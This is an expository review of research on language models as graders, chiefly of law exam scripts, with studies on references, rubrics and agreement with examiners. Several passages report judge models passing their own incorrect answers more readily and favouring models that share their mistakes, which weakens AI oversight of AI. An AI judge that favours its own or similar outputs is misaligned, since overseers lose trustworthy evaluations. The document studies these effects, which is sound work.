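The telephone question is also somewhat ambiguous. According to the reference, the standard permits rather than requires the simplified treatment, so a candidate who used the full treatment could apply IFRS 16 correctly and still fail. However, there is a hint about the expected method in the preceding question.

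Krumdick and colleagues excluded 14% of the answers because the three graders reached no consensus or settled on "not sure". In the labels published with *No Free Labels*, for example, one grader passed GPT-4o's answer to a question about a semiconductor distributor's inventory and two were not sure. Even with the reference, all three graders gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers. Excluding the doubtful answers leaves clearer verdicts, but it also removes the kind of answer that requires a legal examiner to exercise judgment.

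Some pairs also contained the judge's own answer, which was always the incorrect one on questions the judge had failed. Any preference for its own answers therefore lowered its score on those questions and raised it on questions it had answered correctly. The split thus mixes the effects of missing knowledge and self-preference.

All five judges date from 2024, and none is one of the later models trained to reason at length before replying. The prompts did let the judges write out their reasoning, and a reworded prompt gave similar results.

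### Generous verdicts and shared mistakes

The finance study shows that judges without a reference often disagree with experts, and other experiments show that they tend to be too lenient. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) compared verdicts with and without a reference in three languages and found that judges without one tended to pass incorrect answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though that figure is not typical. Where human grades were available, the changes mostly brought the judge closer to them. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge without them, which would show how lenient the judge is on that task.

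Ratings on a scale show similar leniency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts.

The ratings in this 2025 paper clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good when a judge sees each one on its own. The ratings also changed from one run to the next.

A judge may be especially lenient towards answers like its own. In the finance study, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more incorrect answers when grading themselves than when grading other models. The difference was largest when judges had no reference or used their own answer as the reference, and smaller when they had a human-written one. Similarly, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference among judges with reference answers. Models that had answered a question wrongly still graded answers to it accurately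 once they had the reference.

Using a different model as the judge does not fully solve this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested whether a judge favours models that make the same mistakes it does. They measured how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions and, as kappa does, corrected for the agreement expected by chance, which they calculated from the models' accuracy.

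Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would both be right on 25% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 8%, so the expected agreement is 33%. If they actually agree on 60%, the similarity is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.4. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option.

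Nine judges from 2024 then graded free-text answers to the same questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Part of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. Similar models may also write in a similar style, so shared mistakes may not be the only cause.

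Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap in medicine. A specialised grading model made 92 errors on HealthBench, a test of health advice, and three language models acting as judges repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. A panel of judges from different developers therefore protects against error less than one would expect from its size.

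### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

The finance study does not explain why GPT-4o did somewhat better than guessing on questions it could not answer. It may have recognised some facts that it could not produce. To study this under controlled conditions, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of these facts and tested them throughout training.

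The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. Early in training they could do neither, and after enough repetition they could usually do both. The generation-verification gap appeared only in between. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly, so the gap reopened.

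Davidson and colleagues found the same stages in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 using real facts, some written about more often than others. Both model families did well on share prices, and neither fully mastered winning lottery numbers from any year. Basketball scores fell in between. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score about 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Even if it correctly judged every score for the games it could recall, it must have accepted at least 60% of correct scores and rejected at least 76% of incorrect ones for the games it could not. Its verdicts on those games were therefore better than chance, though far from reliable.

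If legal knowledge follows the same pattern, a judge should be able to both state and recognise the content of a famous statute, but do neither for an obscure tribunal decision. Recognition would help only with moderately well-known law. Those rules would also be hard to identify in advance, since Davidson and colleagues could not use the usual measure of training progress to locate the gap between recognising and stating.

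### Why mathematical proofs may be different

*Hard2Verify* reports more encouraging results. Human graders, most with advanced training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, and 58% of the steps were correct. The solutions came from three 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model also checked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it labelled at least as large a share of the steps correctly as it had got right when solving.

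That is a low bar, because a judge that marked every step as correct would label 58% of them correctly. Many weaker models did almost exactly this. GPT-5 averaged 87% across correct and incorrect steps, while GPT-4.1, also from 2025, averaged 56%. The models best at solving hard problems were generally the best checkers, which suggests that checking requires some ability to solve, even in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues also found that solving and checking ability generally rise together, most steadily on problems of medium difficulty.

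Still, a judge can check more of a proof than of a financial or legal answer, because the proof states its premises and the judge can often test a step by working through it again. More reasoning therefore helps. In *Hard2Verify*, switching the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort raised its score from 61 to 75 on a 100-point measure that rewards both catching errors and accepting correct steps. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not meaningfully improve the frontier models' overall accuracy in checking facts. A model can't work out which assets the accounting standard exempts by recalculating the rent on the telephones.

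Finance questions often mix the two kinds of work, and legal questions usually do. A mathematical proof can also leave out something it needs, much as a legal answer can miss an issue. In *Hard2Verify*, one open model passed a proof that covered only one of the necessary cases, but human graders noticed the omission.

### A test with a frontier judge from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the finance experiment with judges from 2026. The closest test is in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, November 2026), which uses 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. A program calculated the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices, so the result does not depend on human graders. Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, answered each question six times, using a different method of looking up information each time, and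 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were correct.

Three judges graded them with the answer key, with source material, or with only the question and the candidate's answer. The source material was up to eight passages from research papers, plus any queries the candidate had made to the database and their results.

| Judge | Kappa with answer key | Kappa with source material | Kappa with neither | False pass rate with key | False pass rate with source material | False pass rate with neither |
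|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.1% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 10.3% | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 17.0% | 25.6% | 58.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model from 2026, graded almost perfectly with the answer key. Without it, Claude failed 31% of the correct answers and was not especially lenient overall, but its leniency varied with the kind of answer. When the candidate had queried the database, its answers were more often correct, but Claude also passed 46.6% of the incorrect ones. This fell to 26.0% when Claude could see the queries, because it could spot mistakes such as an average where the question asked for a median. With the answer key, it was 0.8%.

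The source material helped so little because many questions ask for a statistic across dozens or hundreds of papers, which eight passages cannot settle. An expert with the same passages would also struggle, so this part of the experiment tests the effect of missing data more than that of missing expertise. But Claude also passed 30% of the incorrect answers to questions about a single paper, even with the passages. Such papers report results for many devices, and an incorrect answer can give a genuine figure for the wrong device.

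The results for the two Qwen judges fit the evidence on shared mistakes. When Qwen3-14B answered from memory alone, only 4.2% of its answers were correct. As a judge, it still passed 68% of the incorrect ones, and the smaller Qwen3-8B passed 91%. Both judges ranked answering from memory as the best of the six methods.

Han and colleagues did not test which questions each judge could answer, so their experiment doesn't reproduce the central split in the finance study. But it does show that a much newer judge can still depend heavily on the answer key.

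Looking things up should help more when a single source contains the answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets a judge give a verdict from memory if it is confident enough, and otherwise search the web or decline to grade. The method sets confidence thresholds so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit with high probability. But a judge that confidently relies on repealed law might never search, and a limit on the average error rate does not guarantee that any particular verdict is right.

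### When more than one answer is acceptable

Most of these experiments use questions with one correct answer, and some legal questions are like that. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, two of the researchers graded answers using the official answer and the relevant legal texts. They had no specialist legal training but agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. The judge model passed about 3% of the answers that the human graders failed, but it failed 15% of those they passed, often because an answer was correct but not specific enough.

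An incomplete reference can cause the same strictness. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judges that graded 624 answers against references wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66. The researchers also looked at 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but that human graders found factually correct. On average, judges with only the references gave these about 0.3 out of 1, and judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong.

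*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) distinguishes tasks where the reference is the only acceptable answer from tasks where it is one of many. On 500 test pairs of the first kind, giving the judge a reference raised its average accuracy on correct and incorrect answers from 65% to 92%. Part of that gain is mechanical, because a correct answer in these tasks repeats the reference. For summaries, which can be written well in many ways, the reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

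Long legal answers are often closer to the summaries. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives its judges a reference solution for every case but notes that adequate solutions can differ substantially in wording. Experts may not provide a clear standard either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated how comprehensively models had analysed human rights cases. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09 among the three people, compared with 0.41 among three judge models. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average human rating, at 0.16 to 0.33. Because the people agreed so little, their average is a poor standard, and the judges' higher agreement doesn't show that they were right. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that three examiners gave one Thai bar exam answer marks of 1, 7 and 8, while three judge models all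 gave it 5.5 or 6.

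## Law exam scripts graded by examiners and by models

Law schools keep exam scripts that an examiner has marked, often against a written marking scheme. Researchers can give a model the same scripts and scheme, then compare its marks with the examiner's. Exam scripts resemble a lawyer's work more than short-answer questions do, because each script covers several issues over many pages and a well-argued wrong conclusion can still earn points.

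### Four American final exams

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, marked a large contracts exam and some months later had ChatGPT mark the same scripts with little guidance. He recalls in University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that the two sets of marks correlated surprisingly well. He and five other law professors then ran a more systematic test, reported in *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5, a model from 2025, mark old final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations from leading US law schools, using several prompts.

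*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) compared machine grading with a professor's on 205 law exam scripts. With a detailed rubric, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at up to 0.93. Without explicit guidance, the highest correlation was 0.80. These are the best results, so some exams or prompts gave lower correlations.

The difference between correlations of 0.93 and 0.80 is larger than it looks. Suppose both sets of marks follow a bell curve and the top tenth of the class gets the highest grade. About three-quarters of the professor's top tenth would also be in GPT-5's top tenth at a correlation of 0.93, compared with 56% at 0.80.

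A correlation also doesn't show whether GPT-5's marks were too high or too low overall. That matters less where a school grades on a curve, since a student's grade then depends on rank. Jack Graves, a law professor who has ChatGPT mark his own students' work, makes this point in ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*, calling consistency the main concern under a curve. In a bar exam with a fixed pass mark, marks that were generally too high or too low could change who passes.

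The professors used as a ceiling how closely one professor's grades agree when he or she marks the same exams twice, some time apart. According to the University of Chicago Law School, GPT-5 sometimes came close to that. This is a demanding standard, because two professors may also weigh the same issues differently. Posner adds that every exam probably has a range of reasonable grades. His co-author Daniel Schwarcz goes further in University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Daniel Schwarcz Quoted in Reuters* (2025) and says GPT-5's grades may have been the more accurate ones. He may be right, but a comparison with one professor's marks can't settle it, because it counts every departure from those marks as an error.

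GPT-5 could probably have written good answers to these exams. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model, took law professors' finals in 2025 and earned grades from B to A+ on the students' curve, and GPT-5.5 did no better a year later, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. So the judge that reached a correlation of 0.80 without guidance likely knew most of the law involved. These results don't cover the harder case of a judge that lacks the necessary knowledge.

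### What a rubric and a sample solution add

Al Zubaer and colleagues separated the effects of the two aids on German law exams, which examiners mark from 0 to 18 points, with 4 needed to pass. They had 27 models mark 87 scripts on two cases. Sixteen students answered the public law case in a five-hour mock exam. In it, a city banned feeding pigeons although the ban had not been on the council's agenda, and a resident sued over an order to stop. For the criminal law case, 71 students had several months at home to assess, among other things, a driver who obstructed a car that was overtaking and left after it crashed.

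Every model marked every script three times under each of four prompts. The basic prompt contained the case, the script and the range of marks. The other prompts added instructions for graders together with a sample solution, a rubric or both. The table shows the agreement between five of the models' marks and the human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| Judge | Exam | Basic prompt | Sample solution | Rubric | Both |
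|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Public | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | Criminal | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Criminal | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | Public | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | Criminal | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Public | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Criminal | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
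| Llama 3.3 70B | Public | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Criminal | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

For most judges, the rubric helped more than the sample solution. This is surprising if a lack of legal knowledge is the judges' main problem, because the sample solution contains more law. Al Zubaer and colleagues attribute the result to the rubric assigning marks to each element of an answer. A judge with only the sample solution can detect that a script overlooks the missing agenda item, but isn't told how many marks to deduct. The rubric also supplies some of the law, because it lists the legal points. GPT-5.2 is an exception in criminal law, where it did better with the sample solution alone than with the rubric or with both.

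Al Zubaer and colleagues didn't test the instructions for graders alone, so part of the gain over the basic prompt may come from them. The choice of model matters at least as much as the prompt. GPT-5.1, though newer than GPT-5, reached only 0.36 in public law and 0.09 in criminal law with both aids.

In 2024, Wendlinger and colleagues had already tried grading the same criminal law scripts with two open models, Llama-3 and Mixtral, using a few worked examples in the prompt. The best correlation with the human marks was about 0.06, and they concluded that criminal law exams were too complex for language models to grade. The models had no sample solution or rubric, but the table suggests that this was only part of the problem. Llama 3.3, a later version, still scored close to zero in criminal law when given both, while GPT-5 scored 0.31 without them.

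In public law, GPT-5 with both aids agreed with the instructor at 0.91, the same as assistants who marked with the instructor's rubric. But with only 16 scripts, chance plays a large role. When Al Zubaer and colleagues assigned marks at random, kappa in public law averaged 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across runs. They call their public law estimate preliminary.

### Why agreement was lower in criminal law

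Al Zubaer and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.91 and 0.60 mainly to the different formats of the two exams. Students taking the exam at home could research without limits and wrote about 6,600 words on average, compared with 1,500 in the mock exam. Longer scripts on a more open case contain more lines of argument, and the judge has to assess whether each is legally sound. Models trained to reason at length before replying also performed best in both subjects, which fits this explanation.

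But the two exams also differ in who wrote the rubric and who marked the scripts. The public law instructor wrote the case, the sample solution and the rubric, and then marked all the scripts. In criminal law, research assistants marked the scripts, and another legal expert wrote the rubric afterwards from the instructor's guidance. That rubric may not reflect the weights the assistants had in mind, so a model that followed it faithfully could still give different marks.

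The criminal law scripts also lack a figure for how closely human examiners agree with each other, so it is unclear whether 0.60 is good or poor. With only one case for each subject, the results can't show that criminal law is harder for models to grade than public law.

### Marks at the wrong level

GPT-5 was lenient even at a kappa of 0.91. With both aids, it gave 29% of the public law scripts the same mark as the instructor, 60% a higher mark and 10% a lower one. Its mark was at least two points too high for 27% of the scripts. In criminal law, its errors were larger but went in both directions, with 28% of the marks at least two points too high and 30% at least two points too low.

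On the criminal law scripts with both aids, GPT-5.2's marks correlated with the experts' almost as closely as GPT-5's did (0.59 against 0.60), but its quadratic weighted kappa was only 0.43, whereas GPT-5's was 0.60. So GPT-5.2 ordered the scripts nearly as well as GPT-5, but its marks were too high, too low or spread differently from the experts'. If the spread was the same, a kappa this far below the correlation implies marks about three points too high or too low on average, on a scale where the pass mark is four.

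A model may also use too little of the marking scale. In a study led by the University of Cambridge, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all current in early 2026, marked 761 undergraduate essays from 50 modules at three British universities. Their marks fell into the same degree class as the examiners' in about half the cases, according to *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The models gave slightly lower marks to essays that examiners had given 75, and slightly higher marks to those given 50. Supplying the full marking criteria and the expected distribution of marks did not solve the problem.

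Some of this shift towards middle marks would also occur with a second human examiner. Essays with very high marks include some that the first examiner overrated, so another examiner's marks for them will be lower on average. This effect would not explain why AI tends to give higher marks overall, as Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports.

Combining judges' marks can correct for leniency. Al Zubaer and colleagues formed two panels of three open models each and took either the middle or the lowest of the three marks. With both aids, the lowest mark from the panel of smaller models reached a kappa of 0.49 in criminal law, compared with 0.34 for its best member alone, the largest gain they report. The middle mark from the same panel reached only 0.37. Taking the lowest mark makes grading stricter, so much of the gain probably came from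 offsetting lenient marks rather than from pooling legal knowledge. Subtracting a point or two from one judge's marks might have had a similar effect.

The middle mark worked best for the panel of larger models. It raised kappa from 0.79 to 0.88 in public law but only from 0.45 to 0.47 in criminal law, where it still gave 54% of the scripts at least two points too many. A panel set up for a new exam would probably gain less, because Al Zubaer and colleagues chose the panel members by their results on the same scripts, and the better rule differed between the panels.

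### Eight models as candidates and judges in a Thai bar exam

Unlike the German and American studies, the one by Akarajaradwong and colleagues compares how well a model grades an exam with how well it does as a candidate. In early 2026 they held a mock Thai bar exam with eight language models and 42 people preparing for the real one. It had three questions on partnership and company law, each worth ten points, and 15 of the 30 points would normally be a pass. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote the questions and reference answers beforehand, so no model could have seen them in training.

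The human candidates wrote by hand for three hours. The researchers transferred the models' answers to the same kind of booklet and didn't tell the examiners that some candidates were models. Each examiner marked one question for all 50 candidates. The models averaged 13.1 points and the human candidates 12.0.

All three examiners and 26 judge models then marked the same 15 answers, three from each of five candidates. The judge models included the eight that had taken the exam. They received the same material as the examiners: the question, the official marking regulation, the reference answer and the candidate's answer. The models could not look anything up. Each returned a category from the regulation, a mark and a paragraph of reasons.

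#### How the examiners divided

The regulation scores answers on both the result and the quality of the reasoning. An answer with the right result gets 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. A wrong result with good reasoning can earn 2 to 4 points, more than a right result with unusable reasoning. The regulation doesn't specify how to score a candidate who reaches the right result without citing the decisive provision.

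One question concerned a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors ordered 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The company must pay, because section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a seller who acts in good faith. Three candidates reached that result from the general rule in section 1023 without citing the exception in section 1023/1.

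Examiner A found the reasoning in three of the 15 answers unusable and gave them 1, 1 and 2 points. Examiners B and C found it good on the whole and gave them between 6 and 8. Agreement among the three examiners was measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two raters. Alpha was 0.36 over all 15 answers and 0.73 without the three disputed ones.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined three of the judges more closely: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. In the published marks for the 12 undisputed answers, any two examiners differed by 1.1 points on average, and each of these judges differed from an examiner by an average of between 1.0 and 1.2 points. The three judges were therefore about as close to the examiners as the examiners were to one another, in the level of their marks as well as the order.

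The three judges gave the disputed answers between 5.5 and 7 points. Every explanation they produced mentioned the missing section, which the reference answer made easy to detect, but they gave the omission less weight than examiner A did.

Of the 26 judges, 22 gave the disputed answers an average of at least 5 points, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as siding with B and C. No judge consistently marked as A did. The closest was GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, which gave marks of 5.5, 1 and 0.5, but its marks for the other answers were erratic. A developer who selects the judge that agrees best with the examiners' average will therefore adopt the view of B and C on a point that the regulation leaves open. Three examiners are also too few to show whether A's view is the minority view among Thai examiners.

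The results from two other small models show that a judge can give sensible explanations and still mark badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent reasons but gave every one of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini often identified wrong or incomplete reasoning but still gave high marks because the result was right.

#### Whether better candidates make better judges

The table shows the eight models in both roles. The correlations are with each examiner's marks for the 15 answers. The last column is the average correlation with B and C minus the correlation with A.

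| Model | With A | With B | With C | Average of the three | Exam score (of 30) | Lean towards B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 20 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 20 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 16 | +0.07 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 12 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 11 | −0.29 |
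| GLM-5 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 9 | +0.26 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 9 | +0.30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 8 | +0.36 |

Grok 4.1 Fast was the weakest candidate, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues call it the strongest judge because it has the highest value in the last column. They conclude that choosing judges by their exam results would have picked the wrong models. But the last column measures how much more closely a judge correlates with examiners B and C than with A, so a judge can score well without agreeing closely with any of them. A judge that correlated at 0.7 with all three examiners would get zero, while one that correlated at 0.3 with B and C and not at all with A would get 0.3.

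The average correlation with the three examiners is a better measure of how well a model grades, and it suggests the opposite. The two models with the highest exam scores also had the highest average correlations, and across all eight models the correlation between exam score and this measure was 0.68. With so few models, this falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Three of the 15 answers were Claude's own, which may have affected its result.

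The inverse relation is weaker than the example of Grok suggests. Exam score and the lean towards B and C correlate at −0.34, or at −0.90 without Qwen 3.5 Plus, the only model that leaned towards A. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory. They suggest that a weak candidate may recognise a correct result without being able to assess the reasoning behind it, and so give credit where B and C did. GPT-5.4 Mini graded roughly this way, although it wasn't among the eight candidates.

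### Why the Thai results fit the finance experiment

In the finance experiment in *No Free Labels*, model judges graded badly on questions they had failed themselves, but mainly when they lacked a correct reference answer. The Thai judges had one in the main test, so a model could fail the exam and still grade it acceptably without contradicting that result.

The partnership question shows what the reference answer contributes. One of three partners in a grilled chicken business bought chicken over the other two's objections. Thai law forbids such a purchase as between the partners, but a separate rule makes all three liable to the seller. Candidates who considered only one rule lost most of the points. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 2 out of 10 on this question, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.

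As judges, all three models could read the distinction in the reference answer. Their marks for the five answers to this question agreed at an alpha of 0.79, about the same as the examiners' 0.78. So although GPT-5.4 Pro failed as a candidate, it graded much like a model that had earned almost full marks.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also removed the reference answer from the prompt. Agreement among the three judges over all 15 answers fell from 0.77 to 0.47, and one mark moved by 3.5 points. Removing the marking regulation instead reduced agreement to 0.57. They point out that 0.47 is still higher than the examiners' 0.36, but this comparison is too favourable to the judges because a single dispute accounts for most of the examiners' disagreement. The judges could also agree with one another because they shared a mistake.

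Repeating the finance experiment in law would require removing the reference answer, comparing each judge's marks with the examiners', and splitting the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly. The Thai exam has only three questions, which is too few for that.

### Partial credit and the spread of marks

How well a judge appears to grade depends partly on how much the scripts differ in quality. In the German public law exam, marks ran from 1 to 15 with a standard deviation of 3.9. Suppose a judge's marks differ from the examiner's by a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The two sets of marks would then correlate at 0.89. The correlation would fall to 0.45 if the same judge marked answers whose quality had a standard deviation of only one point, as answers from several experienced lawyers might.

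A wide spread also lets a grader rank scripts without knowing much law, because students who find more issues usually write more and cite more provisions. 张 reports that all three models in the British study gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had a wider vocabulary or used more complex sentences. GPT-5's correlation of 0.80 without guidance may partly reflect such features, although Posner and his colleagues would presumably also give more points to a student who finds more issues.

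Law professors disagree about how to use these results. Schwarcz would mark first and then have a model look for discrepancies, partly because students expect a person to grade them. Graves lets ChatGPT mark first and checks a sample, according to ABA Journal's *Generative AI is now capable of grading law school exams* (2026). Using models to give feedback on practice exams is less controversial. In the same article, Schwarcz recounts his earlier finding that students who received individual feedback in one course also did better in their others. Al Zubaer and colleagues recommend models for practice, but not for grades that count without further validation.

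A single mistake can matter far more in legal advice than in an exam. In a hypothetical exam on English housing law, the abolished section 21 notice is one of six issues and carries 3 of 18 points. A grading model that treats section 21 as still in force gives 3 points too many to every script that makes the same mistake. If 5 scripts in 100 make it, the marks are spread as in the German exam, and the model otherwise marks exactly as the examiner does, the two sets of marks correlate at 0.99. For a tenant who has asked only whether the notice is valid, the same mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

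## How legal benchmarks check their judge models against lawyers

Studies of law exams can use marks that examiners have already given. Researchers who build a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, instead start with thousands of unmarked answers from the models. A program can score multiple-choice answers, but a judge model usually grades written legal arguments. The researchers then ask a few lawyers to grade a small sample and compare the lawyers' marks with the judge model's.

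The sample of answers that lawyers check is often tiny compared with the number the judge model grades. The benchmark LEXam has 2,541 open questions in its test set and results for 35 models, which makes about 89,000 answers, but lawyers checked the judge on only 50 answers.

### Three lawyers and fifty answers in LEXam

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. The judge model receives the question, the professor's reference answer and the candidate's answer, and outputs a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

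One question concerns a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. A clause in the contract sends disputes to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. The question is whether the Swiss Private International Law Act determines the clause's validity if B starts arbitration against A. The reference answer is no, because Switzerland's highest court looks at where the parties to the proceedings live, and A and B both live in Switzerland. A model answered yes and cited the wrong article. The judge model gave this answer 0.2 and pointed out that it left out the case law, which the judge could read in the reference answer.

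Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote the judge's prompt and revised it until they were satisfied with GPT-4o's grading. Three coauthors with Swiss master's degrees in law then each graded the same 50 answers, which took each of them about ten hours. Their marks, on a scale of 0 to 10, correlated with one another at 0.70 on average, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.49 and an average difference of 1.95 points. This level of agreement among the experts is the ceiling for the judge's agreement with them.

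Fan and colleagues tested their judge with the replacement test of Calderon and colleagues, but left out its discount for the judge's lower cost. The judge was a panel of three models from 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B), and the lowest of their three marks counted. The panel's mark was closer than the first expert's to the average of the other two experts' marks on 36 of the 50 answers. In the same comparison, the panel was closer than the second expert on 34 answers and closer than the third on 37.

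That is a clear pass, but winning 71% of comparisons is less impressive than it sounds, because Fan and colleagues found that a grader that gave every answer 3 out of 10 won 51%. It did that well because a single expert's marks are so noisy. Qwen3-32B on its own won 53%, GPT-4o won 66% and Claude Sonnet 4 won 78%.

Taking the lowest mark probably helped by offsetting leniency, as it did in the German exam study by Al Zubaer and colleagues. GPT-4o's marks averaged 1.19 points above the experts'. The researchers also compared twelve judges and panels on the same 50 answers before choosing this one, so it would probably do slightly worse on new answers.

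Measured by correlation with the experts' average score, four single judge models ranked the answers about as well as another lawyer would. If three experts correlate at 0.70 with one another, a fourth whose scores were just as noisy would correlate at about 0.78 with their average. The judge models reached 0.72 to 0.84 on the 37 German answers and 0.88 to 0.94 on the 13 English ones.

It is less clear how far this result applies to other kinds of grading. The three lawyers had seen the judge's prompt, and their instructions were to give 5 points if an answer reproduced about half of the reference answer and 7 if it reproduced about 70%. They also deducted marks for incorrect additions, but the test mostly measures whether a model can compare an answer with a reference as lawyers do. The judge models' marks tended to differ more from the experts' where the experts disagreed among themselves.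 The models' marks also matched the experts' less well on answers written by people, so the result does not validate the judge for student scripts.

### Marked passages in GreekBarBench

*GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge model grades better when lawyers show it what matters in the reference answer. In one question from the Greek bar exams, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with acid from a mislabelled bottle. According to the reference answer, the assistant is liable for her own negligence under article 914 of the Civil Code, and the dermatologist is liable as her employer under article 922. The judge gives separate marks out of 10 for the use of facts, the cited articles and the analysis.

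The simple version of the prompt contains the facts, the question, the reference answer and the candidate's answer. For the other version, lawyers identified the passages of the reference answer relevant to each of the three marks and highlighted the few words that an answer must not miss. Annotating the reference answer takes less work than writing a rubric with points for each element.

Two licensed Greek lawyers graded five models' answers to 87 questions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.74. Chlapanis and colleagues compared the judge models with the lawyers using soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how similarly two graders rank models. For each pair of models, a statistical test on a grader's marks shows how confident one can be that the first model is better. Soft pairwise accuracy is 1 minus the average difference between the lawyers' confidence and the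 judge's. If the lawyers' marks clearly show that one model is better and the judge's marks show no difference, that pair scores 0.5.

| Judge | Simple prompt | With marked passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama-Krikri-8B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.54 | 0.37 |

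The marked passages helped GPT-4.1-mini match the larger GPT-4.1 but made two other models worse, so an aid that works for one judge model needs to be tested again with each new one.

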